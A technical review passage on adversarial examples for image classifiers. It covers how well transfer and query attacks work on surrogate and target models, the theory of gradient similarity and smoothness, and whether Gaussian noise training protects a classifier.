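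The experiments covered three tasks: telling bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, the researchers collected one set of pictures through Bing and another through Google. They trained AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11 on each set at four class balances, from 50/50 to 20/80, for a total of 72 models.

Architecture mattered most, and many attacks had little success when the attacker's model and the target had different architectures. TIFGSM, the strongest attack, was designed for transfer. It came close to 100% success in four of the eight cases on the men-or-women task, which was the hardest for the classifiers. Attacks transferred poorly on bikes and motorbikes, which the classifiers separated almost perfectly. Simple edits such as blurring or covering part of the picture beat the computed attacks in 24% to 30% of comparisons, mostly where the architectures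 differed.

When one class made up only 20% of the training images, it was easy to make the classifier mistake images from that class for the larger class, but very hard to do the reverse. An average success rate can hide this difference.

In C1, the researchers used the same trained model as surrogate and target, so the attacker had the weights and the attack was not gray-box. C2 is closer to gray-box, because the two models share an architecture and a source of images but have different weights. But both were probably fine-tuned from the same public starting weights, which would make them more alike than two networks trained from scratch.

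*DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tests on a larger set of 240 target models, most of which had some defensive training. Two common iterative attacks, BIM and RFGSM, succeeded less than 5% of the time in 24% of evaluations.

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) gives exact rates for four of the cases, measured by attacking five undefended detectors of faked faces with a budget of 9/255 and balanced classes.

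| Case | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 (same model) | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| C3 (different architecture) | 89.8% | 56.5% | 59.9% |
| C5 (same model, images from another dataset) | 65.1% | 48.4% | 45.5% |
| C7 (different architecture, images from another dataset) | 66.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% |

FPBA is an attack that also works on the image's frequency content. For PGD, not knowing the architecture made the attack only about 10 points less effective, a far smaller drop than in the original DUMB tests. The C5 and C7 rows do not show what happens when the surrogate is trained on different data from the target, because Serrano and colleagues trained all the detectors on one dataset and took only the attacked images from another.

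### Same architecture, different weights

Miller and Vosoughi's results are closer to the gray-box setting, because they trained the surrogate and target separately. On CIFAR-10, knowing the target's architecture hardly helped. MI-FGSM examples from a fully trained ResNet-18 reduced accuracy to 15.6% on another ResNet-18, 15.9% on DenseNet-121 and 18.8% on MobileNetV2. Only GoogLeNet was noticeably more accurate, at 26.6%.

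Matching the target's architecture mattered more on ImageNet. For each of five targets, attacks made with a fully trained surrogate of the same architecture left accuracy roughly 11 to 15 points lower than attacks made with the four mismatched surrogates did on average. GoogLeNet, for example, kept 18.1% accuracy when the surrogate was another GoogLeNet and an average of 29.4% with the other four.

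Miller and Vosoughi conclude that an undertrained surrogate of a different architecture can do more damage than a fully trained surrogate of the target's own architecture, which earlier work had assumed was the worst case for a defender. Their ImageNet figures support this for only one of the five targets, SENet-18, and the ResNet-18 surrogate that outperformed the matching one has a closely related architecture. An evaluator should therefore also try undertrained surrogates of the target's own architecture.

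Even when the surrogate and target share an architecture and training data, chance plays a large part in whether an adversarial example transfers, so an average success rate is a poor guide to whether a particular image will work. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) used 102 classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, and compared adversarial examples from two surrogates. The two surrogates gave matching results for how well an example transferred in about 80% of cases. When examples that did not transfer were excluded, agreement fell to 27% for untargeted attacks and 14% for targeted ones.

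Keeping the architecture secret may not help much either. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) inferred it from the magnetic signals of the graphics processor running the model. Surrogates built from the inferred design worked about as well for attacks as surrogates with the exact architecture.

If the attacker cannot learn the target's architecture, no single substitute is clearly best. Folz, Palacio and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders*, found that of four ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 produced the perturbations that transferred best. But *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a large study of commercial image-recognition services, found no dominant substitute architecture.

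### Aiming for a chosen label

Most of the rates above are for untargeted attacks. Targeted attacks transfer much less often. Wang and colleagues gave targeted attacks 300 steps instead of ten, with the same budget. One such attack, SU, succeeded every time on ResNet-50 but averaged only 5.4% on the seven other undefended models. The basic ensemble attack reached 99.7% on ResNet-50, one of its surrogates, but less than 1% on each of the four transformers.

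An attack can succeed much less often when it must produce a chosen label than when any wrong label counts. BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, averaged 84.5% success on the seven models with any wrong label and 27.0% with a chosen one. L2T, which learns which transformations to combine, fell only from 85.5% to 77.6%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed for targeted use generally do better at targeted attacks. However, L2T, which was designed for untargeted use, had the highest targeted success rate among the input transformations they tested. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* also found that untargeted algorithms did better than targeted ones on commercial services, for both targeted and untargeted attacks.

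### Query attacks and how a surrogate helps them

A query attack uses the target's outputs in place of the missing gradient. If the target returns scores, the attacker can estimate one entry of the gradient by slightly raising and then slightly lowering one colour value and comparing the two losses. Doing this for every value of a CIFAR-10 image would take 6,144 queries per gradient, and about 300,000 for a 224 by 224 pixel image. Practical attacks therefore test many values at once or search at random. If the target returns only a label, the attacker has even less information.

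A surrogate model can reduce the number of queries an attack needs, as it did when Suya and colleagues tried transferred examples before running the Square Attack. The attacker can also use the surrogate's gradient to choose which directions to search first.

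## Why do images made to fool one classifier fool another?

A transfer attack works when a change to an image that raises the surrogate's loss also raises the target's. Current theory uses two quantities, gradient similarity and smoothness, to explain when this happens. Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between two models' loss gradients at the same image. Smoothness is how slowly a single model's loss gradient changes as the image changes.

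### A first-order estimate

Let g be the target's loss gradient at an image x, and ĝ the surrogate's gradient at the same image. For a small change δ, the target's loss is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · g

Without g, the attacker steps along ĝ instead. Under an L2 budget ε, the full step is δ = ε ĝ / ‖ĝ‖. The target's loss then rises by

ΔL ≈ ε (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε ‖g‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker would step along g itself and raise the loss by ε‖g‖. The transfer attack therefore achieves a fraction cos φ of the white-box increase. Demontis, Melis and colleagues derived this result in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*

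Suppose the target's gradient has length 2 and the budget is 0.5. A white-box step raises the loss by 1. A transferred step that has a cosine of 0.25 with the gradient raises it by 0.25, so the attacker would need four times the budget for the same effect. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.018 with the gradient, positive or negative, so random noise of the same length raises or lowers the loss by only about 0.018.

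How well an L∞ attack such as FGSM transfers depends on how often the signs of the two gradients agree, with larger entries of g counting for more. If the signs agree on entries that make up 62.5% of the total size of g, the attack gains 62.5% of the white-box increase from those entries and loses 37.5% on the rest, which leaves 25%.

The estimate assumes that the target's loss has a constant slope. If the gradient changes quickly, a curvature term of up to ½σε² also matters, where σ is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction and is higher for less smooth models. With σ = 10 and a budget of ε = 0.5, this term can reach 1.25, five times the transferred increase in the example.

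### What makes a good surrogate

Demontis and colleagues tested three measurements suggested by this analysis: the size of the target's gradient, the cosine of the angle between the target's and surrogate's gradients, and how much the surrogate's loss varies with the sample of data used to train it. Their main image test used handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained the target on 5,900 images and the surrogate on 5,900 others, using six kinds of classifier, from linear models to small neural networks and random forests. Each kind had a strongly regularised version, kept simple during training, and a weakly regularised one.

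For each kind of classifier that could be attacked using its gradients, the simpler version had smaller gradients and resisted white-box attacks better. Simpler models also made better surrogates on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the surrogate data, because their losses were more stable. When the cosine similarity between the surrogate's and target's gradients was higher, the transferred perturbation was closer to the white-box perturbation and caused a larger share of the errors that the white-box attack caused.

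These were small models with two classes, but deep networks show an effect similar to the advantage of a simple surrogate. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) partly attributes failed transfer to rapid local fluctuations in the surrogate's gradient. Averaging that gradient over noisy copies of an image brought it closer to the target's gradient, both when the surrogate and target were two VGG networks and when the surrogate was a DenseNet and the target a VGG.

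### Features that separate models share

The cosine does not explain why separately trained models have similar gradients. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the similarity comes from the data. Images contain faint patterns that predict the label well but that a small change can reverse. Training rewards a classifier for using any predictive pattern, so different classifiers learn many of the same ones.

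In the paper's formal definition, the label y is +1 or −1 and a feature f turns an image into a number. The feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. A useful feature that isn't robust is called a non-robust feature.

To test whether such features predict labels, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary classifier gave it a chosen wrong label, then stored the image under that label. To a person, the whole new training set looked mislabelled. The team then trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

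| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images |
|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered images, wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered images, wrong labels set by a fixed rule | 43.7% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. Gabriel Goh later showed that robust features could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random version. The fixed-rule version is harder to explain this way. If every dog is labelled as a cat in training, for example, a classifier that relies on the visible animal will get ordinary test images wrong. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from the faint patterns.

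Ilyas and colleagues then linked these patterns to transfer. They trained five architectures on a fixed-rule set made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from this set were also the ones that, when trained normally, were fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five architectures are a small sample, but a result by Preetum Nakkiran also supports the link. He constructed adversarial perturbations that do not transfer, and a classifier could not learn anything useful from them. His examples also show that non-robust features are not the only source of adversarial examples.

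Researchers still dispute whether these patterns are properties of the images or products of how classifiers learn. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns remain useful outside the supervised training that Ilyas and colleagues studied. A newer explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and changing one disturbs others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports evidence from toy models and a ResNet-18 that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples, though its researchers could not control superposition directly in a real network. In the synthetic tests of *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the models arranged their features more similarly.

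### Transfer between nearly perpendicular gradients

The gradients of large networks are often almost perpendicular to each other, yet attacks still transfer between the networks. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Yanpei Liu and colleagues found that the cosine between two networks' gradients was close to zero for most images. The Common Weakness attack, from *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023), looks for perturbations in flat regions of high loss that several surrogates share. It raised the average cosine between surrogate and target gradients only from 0.024 to 0.032.

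Random directions on a 224 by 224 pixel image typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so a cosine of 0.024 makes the surrogate's gradient roughly nine times as useful as a random guess. After many steps, the perturbation from an iterative attack can also point in a quite different direction from the gradient at the original image.

Liu and colleagues offered a partial explanation based on decision regions, the sets of images to which a model gives the same label. They plotted two-dimensional slices through the space of images and found that each model classified the image correctly only in a central area. Changing an image enough to leave that area can therefore make several models misclassify it, even if they give it different wrong labels. These differences are also consistent with the much lower success of targeted attacks.

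*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares which parts of the input each classifier is sensitive to under attack. The similarity was consistently positive among adversarially trained classifiers, even across architectures, but near zero among ordinary classifiers and between ordinary and adversarially trained ones. Transfer rates followed the same pattern. Among adversarially trained classifiers, plain PGD transferred about as well as OPS, one of the strongest transfer attacks.

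### An upper bound on transfer

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, proved limits on how often an attack can transfer. Zimmer and Karame (2026), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, adapted the upper limit so that the surrogate F and the target G can have different properties. Their bound is the sum of one term for each model:

Pr(transfer) ≤ R_F + R_G

R = ξ / ( m − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − σε² )

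The symbols in each term have these meanings:

- ξ is the model's average loss on unaltered images.
- m is the lowest loss the model gives to any wrong label on any image.
- B is an upper limit on the length of the model's loss gradient.
- S is the highest gradient cosine between the two models on any image.
- σ is the model's highest curvature on any image, measured as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

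A transfer counts only if both models label the original image correctly and the altered image wrongly. The version given here is for untargeted attacks with an L2 budget ε. It requires both denominators to be positive, so ε must be small.

The square root comes from the angle φ between the two gradients. The direction halfway between them makes an angle of φ/2 with each, and cos(φ/2) = √((1 + cos φ)/2). No direction has a higher cosine than this with both gradients. For perpendicular gradients the value is 0.71, so one step can have 71% of its full first-order effect on each model. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) also points out that an attacker who knows both gradients can move along their average. A transfer attacker does not know the target's gradient, so the bound allows for stronger attacks than this attacker can compute.

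Yang and colleagues concluded that a defender needs both dissimilar gradients and smooth models. They tested this on ensembles, which combine the outputs of several networks, using white-box PGD on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.01. An ensemble trained only to make its members' gradients perpendicular had 0.0% robust accuracy. Also penalising the length of the gradient at each training image raised this to 15.7%, and penalising the longest gradient found near each image raised it to 50.5%.

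### The learning-rate experiment

Zimmer and Karame came to a different conclusion about smoothness, arguing that a less smooth target resists transfer attacks better but is easier to fool with queries. To vary smoothness, they changed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Earlier work had found that training with smaller steps tends to settle where the loss curves more sharply as the weights change. Zimmer and Karame expected the loss to curve more sharply as the image changes, too.

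In their main experiment, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for up to 200 passes over the data and averaged three runs per setting. They attacked 1,000 test images with an L∞ limit of 8/255. The transfer attack was Common Weakness, run on an ensemble of ten surrogates with various architectures and default training settings, including a learning rate of 0.1. The query attack was the Square Attack with 500 queries per image.

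They repeated the test on ImageNet, training for 90 passes. The table gives results for single networks on both datasets.

| Test set | Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
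| ImageNet | 0.1 | 69% | 11% | 34% |
| ImageNet | 0.01 | 65% | 14% | 30% |
| ImageNet | 0.001 | 47% | 20% | 12% |

On CIFAR-10, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 raised accuracy against the transfer attack by 48 percentage points, but lowered clean accuracy by 12 points and accuracy against the query attack by 13. The trade-off was much worse on ImageNet, where accuracy rose by 9 points against the transfer attack but fell by 22 points both on clean images and against the query attack. The accuracies under attack may be slightly too high, because Zimmer and Karame define robust accuracy as the share of images whose predicted label stays the same, whether or not it was correct.

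Their explanation is that a less smooth target has gradients that point away from the surrogate's, so the transferred change is poorly aimed. Someone querying the target is searching the target's own loss, and sharper curvature can put a mistake closer to the original image. They cite a lower limit on the length of a successful perturbation:

‖δ‖ ≥ c/‖g‖ − 2σc²/‖g‖³

Here c is how much the loss must rise to cause a mistake. As σ increases, the guaranteed distance shrinks.

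In the extended version of the paper, Zimmer and Karame measured both quantities directly. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, curvature rose as the learning rate fell. On all 10,000 test images, the median cosine between the target and a surrogate trained at a learning rate of 0.1 fell from about 0.25 when the target's learning rate was high towards zero when it was lowest.

The lower limit on ‖δ‖ applies to every attack, including transfer attacks. A low learning rate therefore makes the transfer attack miss more of the nearby adversarial examples without removing them. The CIFAR-10 network trained at a learning rate of 0.0001 has a robust accuracy of at most 13% against an attacker who can use either method.

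### How much can the bound explain?

The bound gives weaker support to this explanation than Zimmer and Karame suggest. They state that the bound falls as the target becomes less smooth, but in the formula a higher σ makes the denominator smaller and the bound larger. Their argument depends on gradient similarity also falling by enough to outweigh the effect of σ, and they do not prove that it does. They also measured the median similarity, whereas the bound uses the highest value on any image.

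The proof of the adapted bound also has a gap. Yang and colleagues' bound uses a limit on how fast the gradient can change anywhere. Zimmer and Karame replace that limit with the curvature at unaltered images, which can be smaller. A smaller value makes the bound stricter, so the new bound needs its own proof, particularly because the attacked image is some distance from the original.

Even without these problems, the bound would probably not apply at the budget they tested. An L∞ change of 8/255 can have an L2 length of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image. If a ten-class model mislabels even one unaltered image, it has given some wrong label a probability of at least 10%, so m is at most 2.3. Even with a gradient of zero, the denominator can then be positive only if σ is below 2.3/1.74² (about 0.76). Zimmer and Karame plot their measured curvatures on a scale that runs to 75.

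The actual rate can also lie anywhere below an upper bound. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the transfer attack changed the predicted label on 52% of images even though the median cosine was near zero, so similarity at the original image does not fully explain why the attack transfers.

Other evidence suggests that smoothness alone does not determine how well a target resists transfer. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler, smoother targets were less vulnerable. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, found that adversarial training with a large budget makes models smoother. In Zimmer and Karame's comparison, an adversarially trained network did well against both attacks, with accuracy of 86% on clean images, 69% under transfer and 68% under queries. Their best single network without adversarial training, with four training settings tuned together, had 87%,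 51% and 30%.

A simpler reading of the learning-rate results is that the targets became less like the surrogates. Zhang and colleagues found that even changes to the training images, such as blending pairs of them or cutting out patches, reduced gradient similarity. In Zimmer and Karame's tests at the ordinary learning rate of 0.1, a single network trained on all the data kept 0% accuracy against transferred attacks, while an ensemble of seven networks, each trained on a separate seventh of the data, kept 63%. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) also warns that a low transfer rate may come from a poorly matched pair of models rather than a robust target.

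Training surrogates at the target's own low learning rate would help distinguish the two readings. Most of the protection should remain if the target resists because it is less smooth, but much of it should disappear if the target resists because it differs from the surrogates. All ten of Zimmer and Karame's surrogates used the default settings, so their results do not show how well the target would resist a gray-box attacker who knows how the target was trained.

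## What does training on noisy images change in a classifier?

Like a lower learning rate, Gaussian augmentation changes only how a target is trained: the noisy images keep their correct labels, and everything else stays as usual. Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed this as a defence and wrote the goal of training as

minimise over θ the average of L(θ, x + δ, y), with δ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

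Here N(0, σ²I) is the Gaussian noise described earlier, and the average is over all training images and all possible noise. Adversarial training has the same form, but it uses the worst permitted δ for each image instead of averaging over the noise.

Zantedeschi and colleagues expected training on noise to help in two ways. Noise covers many directions around an image, while an attack during training usually covers one. They also expected the classifier's confidence to fall gradually with distance from each training image, which they illustrated with two-dimensional toy data. This second argument is weaker for real images. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.05 nearly always has a length close to 2.8, so a fixed σ gives almost no training examples at shorter distances. Many later experiments draw σ at random, which produces examples at a range of distances.

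### One training step

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used this procedure on CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a maximum σ of 0.1:

1. Take a batch of training images, randomly flipped and cropped.
2. Pick a noise level for the batch, uniformly between 0 and 0.1.
3. Draw a random number at that noise level for every colour value and add it.
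4. Clip the results to the range 0 to 1.
5. Compute the loss on the noisy images with their original labels, and adjust the weights to lower it.

If the random number added is 0.07, a colour value of 0.50 becomes 0.57, while a value of 0.98 becomes 1.05 and is then clipped to 1. The same photograph gets new noise the next time it is used. Each step needs only one gradient calculation, as in ordinary training, and drawing the random numbers takes almost no computation.

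The amount of training noise may differ between two papers that both report σ = 0.1. In this procedure, 0.1 is the maximum and the average is 0.05, whereas other experiments use the stated σ every time.

### Why small noise acts as a penalty

A Taylor expansion shows what the noise adds to the training loss. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ δᵢ ∂L/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ δᵢδⱼ ∂²L/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

Now average over the noise. Each δᵢ averages zero, so the slope terms cancel. The product δᵢδⱼ averages zero for two different colour values and σ² when i and j are the same, which leaves

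average loss ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2) Σᵢ ∂²L/∂xᵢ²

The third-order terms also cancel, because all odd powers of Gaussian noise average to zero. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) shows this in a more general derivation. The first neglected terms are therefore of order σ⁴.

Suppose an image has a single pixel, and the loss is 1.0 at the pixel's original value, 1.5 one step above it and 0.7 one step below. The average loss at the two neighbouring values is 1.1. The slope cancels out in this average, so the extra 0.1 comes entirely from the upward curve of the loss.

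As it stands, this extra term is an odd kind of penalty, because curvature can be negative. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that near the end of training it reduces to a term that can't be. He started with the squared error, ½ Σₖ (fₖ − tₖ)², where fₖ is the network's k-th output and tₖ the value it should have. The second derivative then has two parts:

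∂²L/∂xᵢ² = Σₖ (∂fₖ/∂xᵢ)² + Σₖ (fₖ − tₖ) ∂²fₖ/∂xᵢ²

At the best fit, each output equals the average correct value for images like x, to within an amount of order σ². The errors fₖ − tₖ in the second part therefore nearly average out. Since the noise term already carries a factor of σ², the second part contributes only at order σ⁴, and the remaining penalty is

(σ²/2) Σₖ Σᵢ (∂fₖ/∂xᵢ)²

Minimising the loss on noisy images is then equivalent to minimising the ordinary loss plus this penalty on steep outputs, which is a form of Tikhonov regularisation.

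For the cross-entropy loss with a single yes-or-no output, Bishop derived the penalty (σ²/2) ‖∇ₓp‖² / (p(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of "yes". If p is also the true probability of "yes", this equals σ²/2 times the average of ‖∇ₓL‖². Training with small noise therefore penalises the squared length of the gradient that FGSM and PGD follow. With σ = 0.1, a loss gradient of length 2 adds 0.02 to the loss, and doubling σ quadruples that.

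### How far the derivation applies

Bishop assumed small noise, plentiful data and a network flexible enough to reach the best fit. The first two assumptions are doubtful for image classifiers. Noise with σ = 0.1 moves a CIFAR-10 image a Euclidean distance of about 5.5, and a second-order approximation may be poor that far from the original. Bishop's analysis also relies on the network's errors averaging out over many similar images, but the training set has only one labelled copy of each photograph.

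The number of noise draws also matters. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, point out that noise training matches a gradient penalty only as the number of draws approaches infinity. Training for 200 passes with fresh noise uses only 200 noisy versions of each photograph, although the noise can vary in 3,072 independent directions.

Zantedeschi and colleagues measured the average length of the loss gradient on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It was 0.0609 for an ordinary network and 0.0244 for one trained on noise, a decrease that the derivation predicts. Adversarial training with FGSM gave 0.0748. But when they combined noise training with a change to the activation function, the gradient was longer than the ordinary network's, at 0.0753. Very confident predictions can also shorten the gradient, which is the gradient masking described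 earlier, so this measurement doesn't establish robustness by itself. It also doesn't measure smoothness, because a short gradient can still change quickly.

### From errors in noise to the nearest error

Noise training pushes the nearest adversarial example farther from an image. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connected the distance to that example with the share of noisy copies of the image that a classifier gets wrong, which is much easier to measure.

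Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at an L2 distance d from the image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, and the classifier makes a mistake when it exceeds d. The error rate in noise is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for the distance gives

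d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1, the formula gives these distances:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 0.01% | 0.37 |
| about 3 in 10 million | 0.50 |
| less than 1 in 10⁶⁷ | 1.74 |

Cutting errors from 1% to 0.01% increases the distance to the boundary only from 0.23 to 0.37. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 8/255 can make a change of length 1.74. This change points straight at the boundary only if every colour value has equal weight at the boundary. If the weights vary like Gaussian random numbers, the same attacker moves about 1.39 towards the boundary, nearly four times the distance of 0.37 needed to reach it.

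Stronger noise helps because, at a fixed error rate, the distance to the boundary grows in proportion to σ. But to put the boundary at a distance of 1.74, a classifier would need 99% accuracy in noise with σ of about 0.75, which is large for pixel values that run from 0 to 1.

Adversarial examples look surprisingly close because typical noise gets longer as the image's dimension grows, while the formula gives the same distance to the boundary for a given σ and error rate. With σ = 0.1, typical noise has a length of 0.17 in three dimensions and 5.54 in 3,072, the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image. At a 1% error rate, the boundary is 0.23 away in both cases, so the nearest error to a CIFAR-10 image is more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

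Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to look for the nearest error within an L2 distance of 1. For most images, the distance to the nearest error they found was close to the prediction for a flat boundary. Noise training and adversarial training both increased the tolerable noise level and the distance to the nearest error, though noise training had the larger effect on the noise level and adversarial training on the distance.

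### A limit that needs no flat boundary

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result for decision boundaries of any shape. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of noisy copies, and μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). With a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of all noisy copies have an error within 0.23. A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly, so no other shape gives a larger median distance at the same error rate.

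Ford and colleagues found that their five networks were already close to the limit. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training had increased the distance mainly by lowering the error rate in noise.

The inequality applies to noisy copies, but an attacker usually starts from a clean image. For clean images, the link between noise and distance depends on the boundary being roughly flat. Randomised smoothing avoids this dependence by taking a majority vote over noisy copies, which turns a similar formula into a guarantee.

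### Learning the noise is hard

A network trained on noise still makes many errors in noise. Ford and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on noisy CIFAR-10 images and tested it at the same noise level:

| σ | Training accuracy in noise | Test accuracy in noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00625 | 100% | 96.0% |
| 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% |
| 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% |
| 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% |

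At σ = 0.15, the network classified noisy training images almost perfectly but got more than a fifth of noisy test images wrong, so much of its tolerance for noise was evidently specific to images it had already seen. The gap was smaller on ImageNet because the network fitted its training images less well. At σ = 0.4, accuracy was 78.3% on noisy training images and 65.2% on noisy test images.

The errors were spread across many images. For a CIFAR-10 network trained and tested with noise at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images were misclassified in at least 0.1% of their noisy versions. If the decision boundary is flat, each of these images has a misclassified point within an L2 distance of 0.31, well inside the common budget of 0.5.

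Ford and colleagues also tested six published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and total variance minimisation, on images with Gaussian noise. Other researchers had already shown that these defences were ineffective, and none of them improved accuracy on the noisy images. The test takes little compute and needs no gradients, so gradient masking cannot distort it. But it is little use for judging noise training, because a network trained on noise should do well on noisy images whether or not it resists attacks.

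### Where the flat boundary fails

The flat-boundary formula also has exceptions. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network resists small L∞ changes but is less accurate on noisy images than an ordinary network (78.2% against 96.9% at σ = 0.3). It learned to push each pixel close to black or white, which removes small changes but not large random ones. A defence can therefore do badly on noisy images and still resist the attack it was built for. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was also an exception, because its nearest errors were further away than the formula predicted from its accuracy in noise.

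Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise*, stated the condition more exactly. Near the closest error, the boundary has to fit between two parallel planes that are close together compared with their distance from the image. They proved that, under this condition, the amount of random noise needed to change the label is roughly √n times the distance to the boundary, where n is the number of colour values. As evidence that deep networks meet the condition, they showed nearly flat cross-sections of the boundary along random directions. Such cross-sections can miss sharp bends along the few special directions that an attacker looks for.

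Individual images can also differ from the average pattern. Ford and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices through a clean image and two misclassified points found with random noise. In some slices, the decision boundary was far from the clean image. In others, PGD and random noise led to different wrong labels.

*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) defines average-case robustness as the probability that a classifier keeps the same label under random noise. If the noise stays within the attacker's budget, adversarial robustness depends only on whether that probability is exactly one. An attacker can exploit a small region of errors that barely changes the probability. Training on noise lowers an average loss, so it does little to correct such rare errors.

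### Two opposed predictions for transferred attacks

A transfer attacker follows the surrogate's gradient, so the attack's success depends on the direction of the target's gradient as well as the distance to the target's decision boundary. There are reasons to expect noise training to make the target's gradient less aligned with that of a surrogate trained on clean images.

Training on noisy images makes a classifier rely less on fine detail. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all spatial frequencies, while natural images are strongest at low frequencies, which correspond to gradual changes in brightness. Noise therefore obscures fine detail first. Yin and colleagues added patterns of a single frequency to CIFAR-10 images and found that an ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. A noise-trained network was much less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more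 sensitive to the lowest ones. Training on noise raised accuracy from 67.7% to 92.3% on images with shot noise, the graininess of low light, but lowered it from 90.0% to 71.9% in simulated fog and from 82.3% to 57.0% at reduced contrast. An attack computed on an ordinary surrogate is likely to put part of its limited perturbation into fine detail that largely doesn't affect the noise-trained target.

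Srinivas and colleagues give a second reason. Realistic images fill only a small part of the space of all possible pixel values, and this part is called the image manifold. To classify real images, a network has to respond to changes along the manifold, such as those that make a cat look more like a dog. Responding to changes that lead off the manifold helps much less, but a gradient penalty discourages both kinds of response. Training should therefore remove the off-manifold part of the gradient first.

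In CIFAR-10 experiments with ResNet-18, weak regularisation through gradient penalties, noise-based training or adversarial training left the networks more sensitive to changes off the data manifold than to changes along it. Moderate regularisation reversed this with little loss of accuracy. Excessive regularisation also reduced sensitivity along the manifold, which made accuracy drop sharply.

This could hinder transfer. For example, suppose only 10% of the squared length of an ordinary surrogate's gradient lies along the manifold, while the target's lies entirely along it. The cosine between the two gradients can then be at most √0.1, or about 0.32. The 10% is an illustration, because Srinivas and colleagues compared gradients with those of an image-generating model rather than those of a separate ordinary classifier.

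Zhang and colleagues found that gradient similarity dropped with other kinds of augmentation, which supports this. The drop was generally larger when they altered the training images more strongly. They mainly studied changes to the surrogate, and they did not include Gaussian noise among the four augmentations they tested.

Smoothness leads to the opposite prediction. Training on small noise approximates a penalty on input gradients, and Zhang and colleagues found that such penalties made models smoother more quickly and reliably than penalties on the weights did. If Zimmer and Karame are right about smooth targets, noise training would protect against query attacks but make transfer attacks more effective, because an attacker's surrogates are typically smooth as well.

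The first prediction has somewhat better support, because the transfer bound behind Zimmer and Karame's argument does not show that smoothness alone helps the attacker. Noise training can also shorten the target's gradient, which reduces the first-order effect of any transferred change on the loss. If the gradient became 60% shorter, as in Zantedeschi and colleagues' MNIST measurement, this effect would also fall by 60%, provided the angle between the target's and the surrogate's gradients stayed the same.

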